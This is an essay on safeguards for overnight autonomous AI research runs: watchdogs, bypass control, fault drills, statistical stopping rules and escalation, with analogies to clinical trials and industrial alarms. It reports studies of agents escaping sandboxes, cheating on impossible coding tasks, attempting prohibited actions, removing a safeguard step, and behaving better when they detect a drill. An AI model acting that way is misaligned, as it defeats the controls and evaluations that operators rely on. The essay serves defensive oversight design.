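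NRC guidance lists two ways to rule out common cause failures in the most important digital systems. Designers can make the systems different in every aspect they would otherwise share, or they can test every internal and external state. Testing every state is impossible for an AI agent or a large harness but nearly possible for a timer with 20 lines of code, which is a good argument for keeping the final safeguard that small. The draft of IEC 61508's second part also adds requirements on common cause failures.

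The example run doesn't need voting. It already compares the billed cost with an estimate based on elapsed time and stops when either reaches its trip point, and a false stop wastes at most part of a night's run, which costs $320. Voting makes more sense where stopping is expensive or dangerous, such as when a robot is moving a hot flask.

### Controlling bypasses

People switch off interlocks for good reasons. For example, a technician cannot replace a pressure sensor while the interlock treats the missing signal as an emergency. The danger is that nobody switches the interlock back on, or that the next shift does not know it is off. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators added a requirement that operators be able to see which safety systems are out of service. It appears as "Bypass and Inoperable Status Indication" in an NRC list of the rules for protection systems.

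A researcher might turn off the ten-minute limit at 4 p.m. to debug a slow program, forget about it and start the overnight run at 10 p.m. To prevent this, the harness should require a named person's approval, a written reason and an expiry time for every bypass, and it should block unattended runs while a bypass is active. Changes to a limit should follow the same rules, because raising the spending cap to $10,000 disables it as effectively as deleting it. The agent should not be able to request or grant a bypass during the night.

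Each interlock should carry a sentence saying what it prevents. The user who ran the autoresearch session with the linter had earlier told several agents to improve 15 reusable instruction files. One agent removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented what the step was for and it looked like needless friction. The user caught this in a manual review. A tired colleague could easily make the same mistake with a watchdog.

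### Planting faults

The direct way to test a stop condition is to create the fault it should catch and see whether the run stops. The researcher should do this on the real overnight set-up, since a copy may have different network settings or passwords. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* reviews 22 incidents in which agents acted outside their limits or tried to. In 19 of them, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the internet. One test connection from inside each environment might have revealed many of those routes.

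For the example run, a monthly drill could use the following faults. None of them requires real private data or a real attack.

| Planted fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| `train.py` tries to contact a server that the laboratory owns | The harness blocks and records the attempt, and the server receives nothing |
| One character changes in the scoring function | The harness records no score and puts the run on hold |
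| A trained model has no score after ten minutes | The run goes on hold and both contacts receive a message |
| The billing reader receives a false total of $355 | The machine is off within 15 minutes |
| A training program ignores ordinary requests to stop | The program is dead by 6:15 a.m. |
| Someone kills the watchdog | The run's permission expires and the machine stops within five minutes |
| A dummy password sits in the project folder | The run does not start |
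| The harness replays the log of a normal night | Nothing stops |

The last row tests for false stops, a check people tend to leave out. A harness that halts at everything would pass all the other rows.

The drill should also time the response. The $350 trip point is based on a shutdown time of at most 15 minutes. If shutdown takes 25 minutes in the drill, the run can spend another $6.67 before it stops, and the trip point has to drop by that amount. Afterwards, someone has to remove the planted faults and confirm that every setting has been restored, because a forgotten test setting can bypass the limits.

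One successful drill is weak evidence of how often the stop will work. To show with 95% confidence that it fails at most one time in 20, a laboratory needs 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take about two months of nightly tests. Showing that it fails at most one time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row, which is a reason to doubt claims that a new harness is that reliable.

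Drills should also test the agent's own behaviour, but they give weaker evidence than drills of external controls. An agent that recognises a drill may behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a firewall handles a test connection like any other.

### Recording a safe stop as an outcome of its own

A drill might give the agent a task it cannot complete within its limits, for example by removing a file the task needs. The agent should report the problem and stop, but many tests would count that as a failure. The competing-hazards paper examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated a safe stop as a full outcome in its own right, while 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and out-of-bounds actions, although the paper's literature review says no study records both.

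The paper's model explains why the distinction matters. On each attempt the agent may complete the task, with probability *s*, stop safely, with probability *g*, or take an action that has an effect outside its limits, with probability *e*. Otherwise it tries again. If those chances stay constant and h = s + g + e, the probability of an out-of-bounds effect within K attempts is

**(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]**

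An endless loop like autoresearch never completes its task, so *s* is zero, and Karpathy's instruction never to stop pushes *g* towards zero as well. With *e* at 0.5%, the chance of at least one such effect in 96 experiments is 38%. If the agent also stops safely on 4.5% of attempts, the chance falls to 10%, even though its limits and its tendency to cross them are unchanged. These inputs are invented, and an agent that stopped at random on 4.5% of attempts would run only about 20 experiments a night. A laboratory wants an agent that keeps going while permitted ideas remain and stops when it meets an obstacle it cannot pass legitimately.

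Some evidence suggests that agents cheat less when they can flag a task for a human. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. According to the competing-hazards paper, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of these tasks, but on 9% when it could flag the task instead.

The model also splits *e* into two factors: the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Instructions and training mainly affect the first, while enforced limits affect the second. A log that records only damage can't separate the two. In one study that the paper cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Counting only the completed actions would make the model look half as willing to break the rules as it was. A harness that blocked every attempt would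 make the same model look perfect until something like a changed firewall setting let an attempt through.

The log for the example run should therefore record how the night ended: at the planned time, by a safe stop from the agent, by an automatic stop, or because the money ran out. It should number the attempts and record each one, whether or not the harness blocked it. It should also record whether the agent tried to stop and whether the harness then ended the run. In one Anthropic test from the paper's list of incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a command to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. A record of only the final outcome would have made it look as if the agent had refused to stop, so the monthly drill should include a night on which the agent gives the stop command itself.

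## Stopping on results: the data monitoring committee's method

A run that stays within every limit should still stop if its results have already answered the question or if continuing won't answer it. This is harder to judge than whether a run has reached its spending cap, because results are noisy and anyone who checks them often enough will eventually see what they hope or fear to see. Clinical trials have the same problem with higher stakes. A trial that runs too long keeps giving some patients the worse treatment, and one that stops too early may persuade doctors to use a drug that doesn't work.

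### What the committee sees and what it can do

Researchers usually blind a trial, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the new drug. Someone still has to compare the groups during the trial, in case the drug is killing people. In 1967 outside advisers to NIH proposed giving this job to a formal committee, because the people running a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively.

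The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials in the United States, published its most recent advice on data monitoring committees as a draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Advarra, a company that supports such committees, confirmed in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (31 July 2026) that the draft was not yet in effect. The 2006 version still applies until FDA finalises the draft.

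A committee works under a written charter that sets out the questions it will address, when it will meet, which data it will see and what it may recommend. Members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. FDA also wants the charter to rule out redesigning the trial after members have seen the comparison, since they might pick whichever measure of success happened to look good. Advarra adds that the charter should settle how quickly the sponsor must respond to a recommendation and what happens if the sponsor disagrees.

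Committee members may take a fee but should have no other financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong opinions about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. Often only the members and the statistician who prepares their reports see how the groups compare. FDA counts these comparisons as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B. The committee gives the sponsor a recommendation, most often to continue the trial as designed, and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

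An autoresearch agent has no such separation. Hiding the score from it would stop the loop from working, but the harness can keep a second test text and show the agent's scores on that text only to the reviewer. If the visible score keeps falling while the hidden one doesn't, the agent is probably fitting quirks of the visible text. The hidden text stays useful only while nobody uses its scores to choose edits.

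Limiting the monitor to recommendations carries over less well, because the person in the sponsor's role is asleep at night. An overnight monitor should be able to pause the run itself and leave the decision to resume to a person.

FDA says that convening a committee for a short trial may be "impractical and of little value". It suggests instead planned pauses, for example before raising a dose, or an independent monitor who can work faster than a committee. Both suit an eight-hour run. The harness can pause before a riskier step, such as moving from a simulator to a real instrument, and a small program with fixed rules can check the results between pauses.

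### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers check the results once, at the end of the trial. They will announce a difference if the groups are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. (A standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.) They will be wrong 5% of the time. If they instead check five times, at equal intervals, and stop the first time the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, they will be wrong about 14% of the time. Ten checks raise the figure to 19% and twenty to 25%. The chances of error don't simply add up, because each check includes the data from the previous one.

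The remedy is to demand more at each look. Here are three standard sets of thresholds for five looks, in standard errors.

| Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's constant threshold makes early stopping easiest but makes it harder to succeed at the final look. A trial that finishes with a difference of 2.2 standard errors fails, although it would have succeeded without the early looks. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which is almost impossible to reach at the first look but, by the last, is only slightly higher than the threshold for a trial with no early looks. Both methods keep the overall error rate at 5%.

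The Haybittle–Peto rule is the easiest to remember. It allows an early stop only when the effect is at least three standard errors from zero, and it applies the ordinary 5% threshold at the end. Each early look adds at most 0.27 percentage points of false-positive risk, so with four early looks the total is at most 6.1%, and the true figure is closer to 5%.

These tables assume a fixed number of looks, but committees sometimes need to meet at other times. *Alpha spending* allows this. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a function that specifies how much of the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm can be used by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, they set the threshold so that the total chance of a false alarm so far matches that function. With half the data in, a function modelled on O'Brien–Fleming allows about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points, and one modelled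 on Pocock allows 3.1.

The looks can then fall at irregular times, but their timing should not depend on the results. Scheduling an extra look because the trend is exciting weakens the guarantee, and an agent that decides when to check its results could easily do this.

### Stopping for harm and for futility

Committees usually demand less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. If a drug is killing people, waiting for certainty means more deaths, and nobody needs a precise estimate of how dangerous it is. The exception FDA gives is a drug that also seems to be working. A committee may then want firmer evidence of the harm, so that it can weigh the harm against the benefit. Members should therefore see the effectiveness data even when safety is their main concern.

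The same asymmetry makes sense for a research loop. A false stop at 1 a.m. wastes part of a night, while continuing might damage a shared server. However, the harness checks far more often than a committee does. A test for trouble with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied independently after each of 96 experiments, will stop 62% of healthy nights. To keep false stops to one night in 20, each check's false-alarm rate must be no more than about 1 in 1,900. A lenient rule for harm therefore needs a fairly clean signal or fewer checks.

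*Futility* means that a trial is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. Statisticians estimate this with *conditional power*, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about the remaining data. For example, a trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect might show a difference of only 0.5 standard errors at the halfway point. Its chance of success is about 4% if the present trend continues, but 39% if the drug is as good as the designers hoped and the first half was unlucky. A committee that ignored the second figure might abandon a useful drug.

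The rule "pause after 30 experiments without improvement" is a futility rule, and the researcher can estimate its risk of missing improvements in the same way. If each experiment has a 5% chance of a real improvement, 30 in a row will still fail 21% of the time. If that happens by 3 a.m. in the example run, 36 experiments remain. Running them would cost $120 and have an 84% chance of finding at least one improvement, or 30% if the true chance per experiment is 1%. The researcher can roughly estimate the rate from earlier nights, and should do so before choosing 30 as the limit.

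### Two Dutch trials

How much of this should go into fixed rules? Two Dutch trials made different choices.

CAIRO6 tests whether chemotherapy before and after surgery helps patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* (Rovers, Bakkers and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for 358 patients, with interim analyses after 80, 160 and 240 of them have completed treatment. The trial's data monitoring committee has a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician. The trial ends at the first analysis if fewer than half of the chemotherapy group complete the surgery, or if the percentage of patients with major complications after surgery is at least 20% higher in that group.

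The complications rule has a flaw like those in the one-log rule, because "20% higher" can be read two ways. Suppose 12 of the 40 patients in the surgery-only group, or 30%, have major complications. If "20% higher" means a fifth more, the trial stops at 36%, which takes 15 patients in the chemotherapy group. If it means 20 percentage points, the trial stops at 50%, which takes 20. The protocol also gives no numerical rules for the second and third analyses. The data monitoring committee advises and a steering committee decides, but the steering committee must tell the ethics committee whenever it departs from the advice, a simple requirement that makes the advice hard to ignore.

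The MR CLEAN trial tested whether doctors should treat strokes by going into the blocked artery to dissolve or remove the clot. Under its protocol, *MR CLEAN, a multicenter randomized clinical trial of endovascular treatment* (Fransen, Beumer and colleagues, 2014), the committee needs "proof beyond reasonable doubt" before it advises stopping. The protocol says the criteria for such proof "cannot be specified precisely", but offers as a guide that a difference of at least three standard deviations on a major outcome may be needed. This is the Haybittle–Peto idea, though the protocol doesn't name it.

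There are no detailed safety stopping rules either. Under the protocol, three consecutive deaths at one hospital within 30 days of the same treatment trigger a closer look, as does a death rate above 50% over ten cases. This is sensible for severe strokes, where three deaths in a row may have nothing to do with the treatment.

CAIRO6's approach is the safer starting point for an overnight loop because a program can apply it while nobody is awake. MR CLEAN's triggers are also useful, as long as the harness pauses the run until someone has taken the closer look they call for.

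### Ninety-six chances to be lucky

Fransen and colleagues note that with a threshold of three standard deviations "the number of interim analyses is of little importance." That is reasonable for a committee that looks at one comparison about once a year, but not for a research loop, which makes a new comparison every five minutes.

Two training runs of the same program will score slightly differently if they use different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the program's random choices. One noise unit is the standard deviation of such scores, assumed to be 0.001 bits per byte in the example run. If the agent makes 96 useless changes in a night, and the researcher knows the starting version's average score exactly, each change has a 2.3% chance of beating that average by at least two noise units. About two changes will do so on a typical night, and the best of the 96 will look about 2.5 units better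 than the starting version, an apparent gain of 0.0025 bits per byte. Even with a threshold of three units, at least one useless change will pass on 12% of nights.

Autoresearch has no threshold, so the agent keeps any edit that lowers the score. Starting from a single noisy score, it would keep about four of the 96 useless edits on average, and the chart in the morning would show the score falling step by step.

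### The MIT stopping rule

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the MIT study of spacecraft controllers, has one of the more careful stopping rules for a research loop. The harness ends the search as soon as any of these happens:

- the running time exceeds its budget;
- the number of successful experiments reaches a cap;
- the best score reaches the target;
- the total number of rounds reaches a cap;
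- three proposals in a row fail or are invalid;
- spending on the language model exceeds its cap;
- progress has reached a plateau.

Four of these are budgets, and the rule about failed proposals detects a malfunctioning agent. Only the target and the plateau depend on how good the results are. None of the seven checks for harm, which is acceptable when a failed experiment only sends a simulated spacecraft off course.

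A design can meet the target by luck because the target applies to single scores. In the docking problem, where lower scores are better and the target was 0.7, one design's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 across seeds. A design with the same spread and an average score of 0.9 would meet the target about one time in five.

The harness declares a plateau when none of the last six successful experiments has beaten the earlier best by at least one noise unit. If that earlier best was lucky, real progress can look like a plateau. Suppose it scored 2.5 units above its true performance, and the agent then finds six designs that are each truly two units better. There is a 66% chance that none of them beats the recorded score by the required unit, and the search ends even though all six are improvements.

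The noise unit can also be too large once the loop has improved. For the rendezvous problem, the researchers measured noise on a baseline controller that missed its destination by 4.04 metres on average, give or take 0.26. If the plateau test uses 0.26 metres as its unit, then once a controller misses by less than that, no later one can improve on it by a full unit, because a miss can't be smaller than zero. The best controller's own noise was only 0.007 metres. A loop that improves this much should measure the noise again near its current best.

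The agent can also ask to stop after doing the minimum work described earlier. It must submit a conclusion and a list of what it tested, and the harness rejects claims of success when the score has not reached the target. Before each experiment, the agent must also write down a result that would count as failure, which makes it harder to explain away a bad score later. These are good remedies for an agent that quits early, but they should apply only when the agent says it has finished. If it asks to stop because something seems wrong, the harness should hold the run at once, however few experiments it has completed.

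### Running the best result again

After the search, the MIT researchers retrain the leading designs with ten new seeds so that luck in the original score doesn't carry over. They accept a design only if its average beats the baseline's by at least two noise units and it meets the safety requirement on every seed.

On the docking problem, this changed the winner. The best single score, 0.33, came from a small network that averaged 0.61 when retrained, so the researchers chose a larger network that averaged 0.38 with much less variation. The gains on the two problems were 5 and 15 noise units, large enough that almost any test would have confirmed them.

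The two-unit gate would be too strict for a loop that looks for small gains. With ten seeds on each side, a useless design has about four chances in a million of passing, assuming the researchers know the noise accurately. But many useful changes to a language model may improve it by only one unit, and a design that is truly that much better passes only about 1% of the time.

The example run could use a less strict test. The agent searches until 4.20 a.m., using 76 of the 96 experiments. The harness spends the last 20 retraining the starting version and the three best candidates, five times each with fresh seeds, which costs about $67. If the harness accepts any candidate whose average beats the starting version's by 1.35 noise units, a night of useless changes has at most a 5% chance of producing a false success. A true gain of two units passes about 85% of the time, and a true gain of one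 unit passes 29% of the time. The researcher can rerun near misses the next night.

### Checking as often as one likes

Fixing the number of retraining runs in advance can waste money if the answer is obvious after three. *Always-valid inference* is a family of methods that allow checking the results after every run and stopping at any time, for any reason.

One of its tools is the *e-value*, which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that a change is useless. The gambler starts with $1. Each round, the harness trains the old and new versions with fresh seeds and sees which scores better. If the change is useless, each version wins half the time. The gambler stakes half of the current money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These average to 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit from a useless change. A theorem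 Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that, if the change is useless, the chance of the money *ever* reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The harness can therefore check the total after every round and accept the change when the total reaches $20.

Eight straight wins are enough to reach $20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With a fixed plan of five rounds, five straight wins would have met the usual 5% standard, so being free to look at any time requires more wins. If the new version is good enough to win 80% of rounds, reaching $20 takes roughly 16 rounds, or 32 five-minute experiments, which is a third of the night. Bets that use the size of each difference, and not only which version won, usually need fewer rounds.

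A *confidence sequence* does the same job for estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned look. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain it. For *n* runs with a known noise level σ, one version is

**average ± σ × √[(n + 1) × ln((n + 1) ÷ 0.05²)] ÷ n**

After ten runs this gives ±0.96 noise units, compared with ±0.62 for the ordinary interval.

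These methods correct for repeated looks at one comparison, but not by themselves for making many comparisons. An agent that gave each of 96 useless changes its own $1 could still produce up to five false successes on average. To keep the chance of any false success during the night to 5%, the target has to rise from $20 to 96 × $20, or $1,920. If the agent instead searches freely and gives only the three best candidates a fresh test, a target of $60 is enough.

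### What agents do with early results

An agent may not act on the interim results it is given. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave three low-cost language models a year in a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. A crop takes 180 days, and stopping early destroys it. The models could read sensors while the crops grew in half of the trials, and saw only each finished crop's totals in the rest.

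The sensors made almost no difference. In at least 94% of the trials with sensors, the models waited for the first crops to finish before planting anything new, although they could have planted empty compartments mid-season. They stopped a growing crop in one of 288 such trials.

The models may have been right to leave the crops alone. Stopping a crop was expensive, the early data were weak, and a conventional optimisation program gained nothing from using the mid-season readings to plan two of its compartments. The study is evidence, though, that an agent with access to monitoring data may hardly consult it. Before the second planting, the models read a sensor only six to eight times on average, although the sensors took measurements every five minutes for months.

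Other studies found agents continuing after they had good reason to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged a source's results useless but kept querying it, and rarely gave up after five such judgments. When they were told their budget, the main effect was to move their stopping point to the deadline. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with a permanent obstacle. After seeing enough evidence that the obstacle was permanent, the agents used an average of 54.5% of their remaining budget on further attempts. Changing the tools available to them cut that to 25.2%.

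The agents in *Long-Horizon Scaling* had the opposite fault. On FrontierSWE, a set of long software tasks, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Both faults seem to arise because the agents' decisions to stop depend only loosely on the evidence. A harness that applies a stopping rule to its own record of the scores doesn't rely on the agent's judgment about when to stop.

### A successful experiment that didn't count

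The most encouraging case comes from a physics laboratory in Yokohama. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents studying defects in diamond whose brightness depends on the microwave pulses they receive. The agents worked out that ten calibration measurements should be enough to predict the response to any sequence of up to three pulses. They then tested the prediction on four sequences they had held back.

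The lead agent had fixed the rules before the measurements began. The result would support the theory if it met ten accuracy criteria and passed every control. It would contradict the theory if it passed the controls but a prediction was clearly wrong. Any other result, including any run that failed a control, would be inconclusive.

The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, which checked that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount made no difference. The signal had drifted upwards by 7.6% during the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11.48, when somebody switched on the room lights. Because the experiment alternated between two programs every ten minutes, each had sampled a different part of the drift. The lead agent ruled the run inconclusive.

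The agents then changed how they took the measurements but kept the same criteria. One short pilot failed the controls again and a second passed. The final six-hour run passed everything. The measured difference between the held-back sequences was 40.0 ± 0.4, in the experiment's units, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3. The two simpler competing methods predicted zero.

Much of the credit for this belongs to the rule, which did not allow the first run to be called a success. Mansouri and colleagues present the episode as scientific judgment by the agents, and an agent did write the rule, but it is easy to imagine that agent relaxing the controls after seeing ten good results. This is also only one investigation, in which human researchers set the limits on voltage and power and a separate safety agent had to approve the experiment. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum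 Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of responsibility in another diamond laboratory, where an agent chose to add a measurement to check a weak signal while ordinary code controlled the hardware and enforced the safety limits.

Repeating an experiment until it passes is normally another way to pass by chance. It was more defensible here because the agents repeated the experiment because its controls had failed, and the control results don't depend on whether the theory is true. If the agents had repeated it until the accuracy criteria passed, they would have needed a stricter threshold for each new attempt.

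Autoresearch can drift too. It trains each model for a fixed five minutes, so if a colleague starts a heavy job on the shared server mid-run, every later model gets less training and a worse score. Good ideas would then look useless, and a plateau rule might stop the run early. As a control, the harness can retrain the untouched starting version after every 12 experiments, which takes up to eight of the night's 96 slots and costs about $27. If the starting version's score moves by more than three noise units from its known average, the harness marks the experiments since the last good control as inconclusive and puts the run on hold.

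## Escalating to a person, halting safely and restarting

When a hold stops new experiments, somebody has to hear about it, work out what went wrong and decide whether the run should go on. That person is usually asleep overnight, so the run plan has to specify in advance what triggers a call, whom the harness calls, what it shows them, how long it waits and what it does if nobody answers.

### How quickly the older practices call someone

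Under the current rules for NIH-funded laboratories, an institution has 30 days to report a significant accident, illness or violation to NIH. It must immediately report an overt exposure at biosafety level 2, and an overt or potential exposure at level 3 or 4.

The August 2026 draft would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days. This would apply to a possible laboratory-acquired infection, a release that could affect the community, any incident at level 3 or 4, a level 2 exposure that needs treatment specific to the organism, and any breach of the policy, such as working without approval. Animal bites and simple first-aid cases at the lower levels would be reported only to the institution's own committee. Laboratories generally wouldn't have to report a minor spill they had cleaned up properly.

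A deadline in hours is better than "immediately", which NIH and EcoHealth interpreted very differently. But NIH's wording, "within 24 hours or as soon as the institution becomes aware", leaves some doubt about when the 24 hours begin. A laboratory working with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly, must report a theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*. After a theft or loss, it has seven days to submit the completed form, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

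The laboratory relies on an emergency plan that its committee adopted in advance, rather than on these deadlines, to limit the harm from the incident itself. Somebody is already cleaning up the spill or treating the worker before NIH knows about it. A research loop can divide the work in the same way. The harness acts within seconds on instructions that a person has approved and sends a short notice within a minute. The researcher later writes the full account and any report that the law requires of AI developers.

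NIH's draft also covers equipment failures at levels 3 and 4 that could have caused a release, even when the backup worked. In the example run, the equivalent is the ordinary timer failing overnight and the watchdog ending the run instead. No harm is done, but one of the two protections is broken, and the researcher should know by morning. People who expect to be punished for a near miss have a good reason not to report it. For less serious near misses, NIH proposes voluntary, confidential reports to a new national centre, and promises not to use them for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or an environmental release.

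If patients start dying unexpectedly, a data monitoring committee can meet between its scheduled dates, usually by phone and often within days. US rules also give a drug's sponsor seven days to tell FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days for other serious ones. Since the committee only makes recommendations, a trial can go on enrolling patients while the committee arranges a meeting, unless the sponsor pauses enrolment first. An overnight loop should always pause first, because it could complete another 576 experiments in the two days it might take to arrange a meeting.

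### Alarm limits in control rooms

Only industrial control rooms work at close to the speed of a research loop. Engineers there use *alarm* to mean a signal that requires an operator to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for a defined response to every alarm and enough time for the operator to carry it out before conditions get worse.

The two main guides are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, and ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2. EEMUA is a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA is an American society of automation engineers. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their numerical targets. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem,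 act and see the reading start to recover. About two in ten minutes is tolerable, and more is poor. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives the same upper limit, expressed as 12 alarms an hour.

An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in this state. The guides also recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since a high priority means little if most alarms have it.

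The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales shows how a flood of alarms can lead operators to miss a serious problem. After lightning disrupted the plant, alarms arrived every two or three seconds for hours, and several operators failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the two people on duty had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about 125 times the target rate for each person.

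Many plants have struggled to meet the target even in normal operation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles had less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter had one or two. The survey is more than 20 years old, but it covered refineries and petrochemical plants, which had strong reasons to take alarms seriously.

The example run completes 12 experiments an hour, so one alarm per experiment would reach the upper limit for an operator who is on shift and watching a screen. The limit needs to be far lower for a sleeping researcher.

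### The arithmetic of false calls

Suppose the harness applies a check after every experiment and calls the researcher whenever the check fails. The check is wrong only 2% of the time. Over 96 experiments, the chance of at least one false call is

1 − 0.98⁹⁶ = 0.86,

so somebody wakes up for nothing on 86% of nights. The average is almost two false calls a night. If a problem that really needs a person comes up on one night in 50, the researcher will get about 96 false calls for every real one, and will have silenced the phone long before the real one comes.

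Repeating the check before calling a person makes false calls much less likely. If the two results are independent, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time, and the chance of a false call falls to about 4% a night, or one night in 27. But a broken scoring program will produce the same error both times, so to make the results more independent, the repeat should use a fresh process and, where possible, a different measurement.

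A strict check can pause the run and leave a silent message, and only a much narrower set of conditions needs to trigger a phone call. False stops still waste computing time, but they don't lead people to ignore calls.

### Writing the escalation rule

The system should call the researcher at night only if something could get worse before morning even though the run is on hold.

| Response | When to use it | Example |
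|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Harm could continue during the hold | The power-off command fails, or project data have left the server |
| Silent message and hold | The run has stopped and can safely wait | An edit lowers the score by more than 0.02 |
| Morning report | The run can continue within its limits | The harness blocks one request for network access |

Under this scheme, almost nothing in the example run would alert someone by phone. A run that controls a furnace or a robot would have more entries in the top row.

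The harness should call a named person who knows the system and can switch it off, then a named deputy. If the run may have affected somebody else's computer or data, the harness should call the owner too. The agent should not place these calls, because it may have caused the problem or may describe it badly. Every contact must be reachable on the night of the run.

**What they are shown.** A person who has just woken up needs the condition that tripped, the measured value and its limit, what is still running and the choices available. A message for the implausible score might read:

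> The run went on hold at 1:02 a.m. An edit lowered the score from 0.980 to 0.955, a drop of 0.025 against a limit of 0.02. No experiment is running. The machine will save its state and switch off at 1:32. You can end the run now or leave it until morning. If you do nothing, it stays on hold.

The edit and the harness's log should be one click away. The agent's explanation can go underneath, labelled as such. It may be useful, but a reader who sees it first could accept it without looking at the evidence.

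**How long the harness waits.** A call is useful only if a person can respond before the run reaches the forbidden state. In the earlier disk example, free space could fall from the trip point to the limit in 70 seconds. Nobody can wake up and log in that fast, so the harness has to kill the program itself. A run that spends $40 an hour and has $60 left gives a person 90 minutes. A reasonable plan is to phone the researcher, call again after five minutes and try the deputy after ten. The monthly drill should occasionally include a real call at 3 a.m. to measure how long someone takes to answer and log in.

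If nobody answers, the run stays on hold, because silence must never count as permission to continue. If holding isn't enough to prevent harm, the harness moves to the next safest action in the plan, such as cutting the machine's power. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* notes that the process industry's safety standard allows an operator's response to an alarm to form part of a safety system. That is plausible for a trained operator in a staffed control room, but a researcher may be asleep or away from their phone. Their response can improve the outcome, but the plan should be safe without it.

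### PACE-SIMS, a run that called for help

The best worked example of these choices comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an August study in which an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, ran a form of mass spectrometry that knocks atoms off a surface with an ion beam and identifies them. The method destroys the spot it measures, so an agent that carries on after a fault uses up material that cannot be recovered.

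The samples were four thin films of tungsten oxide, each with a buried layer rich in the isotope oxygen-18. The researchers did not tell the agent the films' compositions or their order on the holder. Planning took 20 to 30 minutes. The researcher described the questions, the quality requirements and the permitted corrections in plain English, and the agent turned them into a plan and then into a program. A person had to approve the run twice, first to confirm that these were the right measurements and again, once the program was written, to confirm that it was safe to run on the instrument. The researcher could start the run only after both approvals, and had to do so by hand.

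The planning conversation caught serious mistakes, including a setting for the height of the sample stage that would have put every measurement position out of bounds. But the paper's supplement describes the two approvals differently. In that version, the first review checks the list of positions and confirms that the agent has seen no earlier results. The second approves the plan, and the agent writes the program afterwards. It is therefore unclear how carefully anyone read the finished program, which contained the safety limits.

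Once the run began, the program paused after every measurement and waited for the agent's decision. Some quality criteria were *hard*, meaning that a failure automatically made the measurement invalid. Others were *advisory*, and the agent could judge whether a deviation mattered. It had four permitted decisions:

- accept the measurement and go on;
- correct a setting by a fixed formula, discard the measurement and repeat it at a spare location;
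- repeat it once at a spare location with the same settings;
- escalate to the operator and hold the run.

The agent could act only by writing its decision to a shared record, and the program determined when that decision was safe to apply. Four layers of safeguards limited the damage from a bad decision: hardware interlocks, limits enforced by the program, an interface that offered only certain commands, and human oversight. The agent could hold the run, but could stop it only if the operator had granted that permission for the session.

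The session produced 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, and the agent rejected five of them. It rejected three because the plan required 50 to 60 data points across each film, and one ion beam setting did not suit all four films. The second film gave 48 points, the third 66 and the fourth 45. The formula for the new setting multiplied the current one, 11, by the number of points and divided by the target of 55. This gave 9.6, 13.2 and 9, which the agent rounded to 10, 13 and 9. All three repeats fell within the required range.

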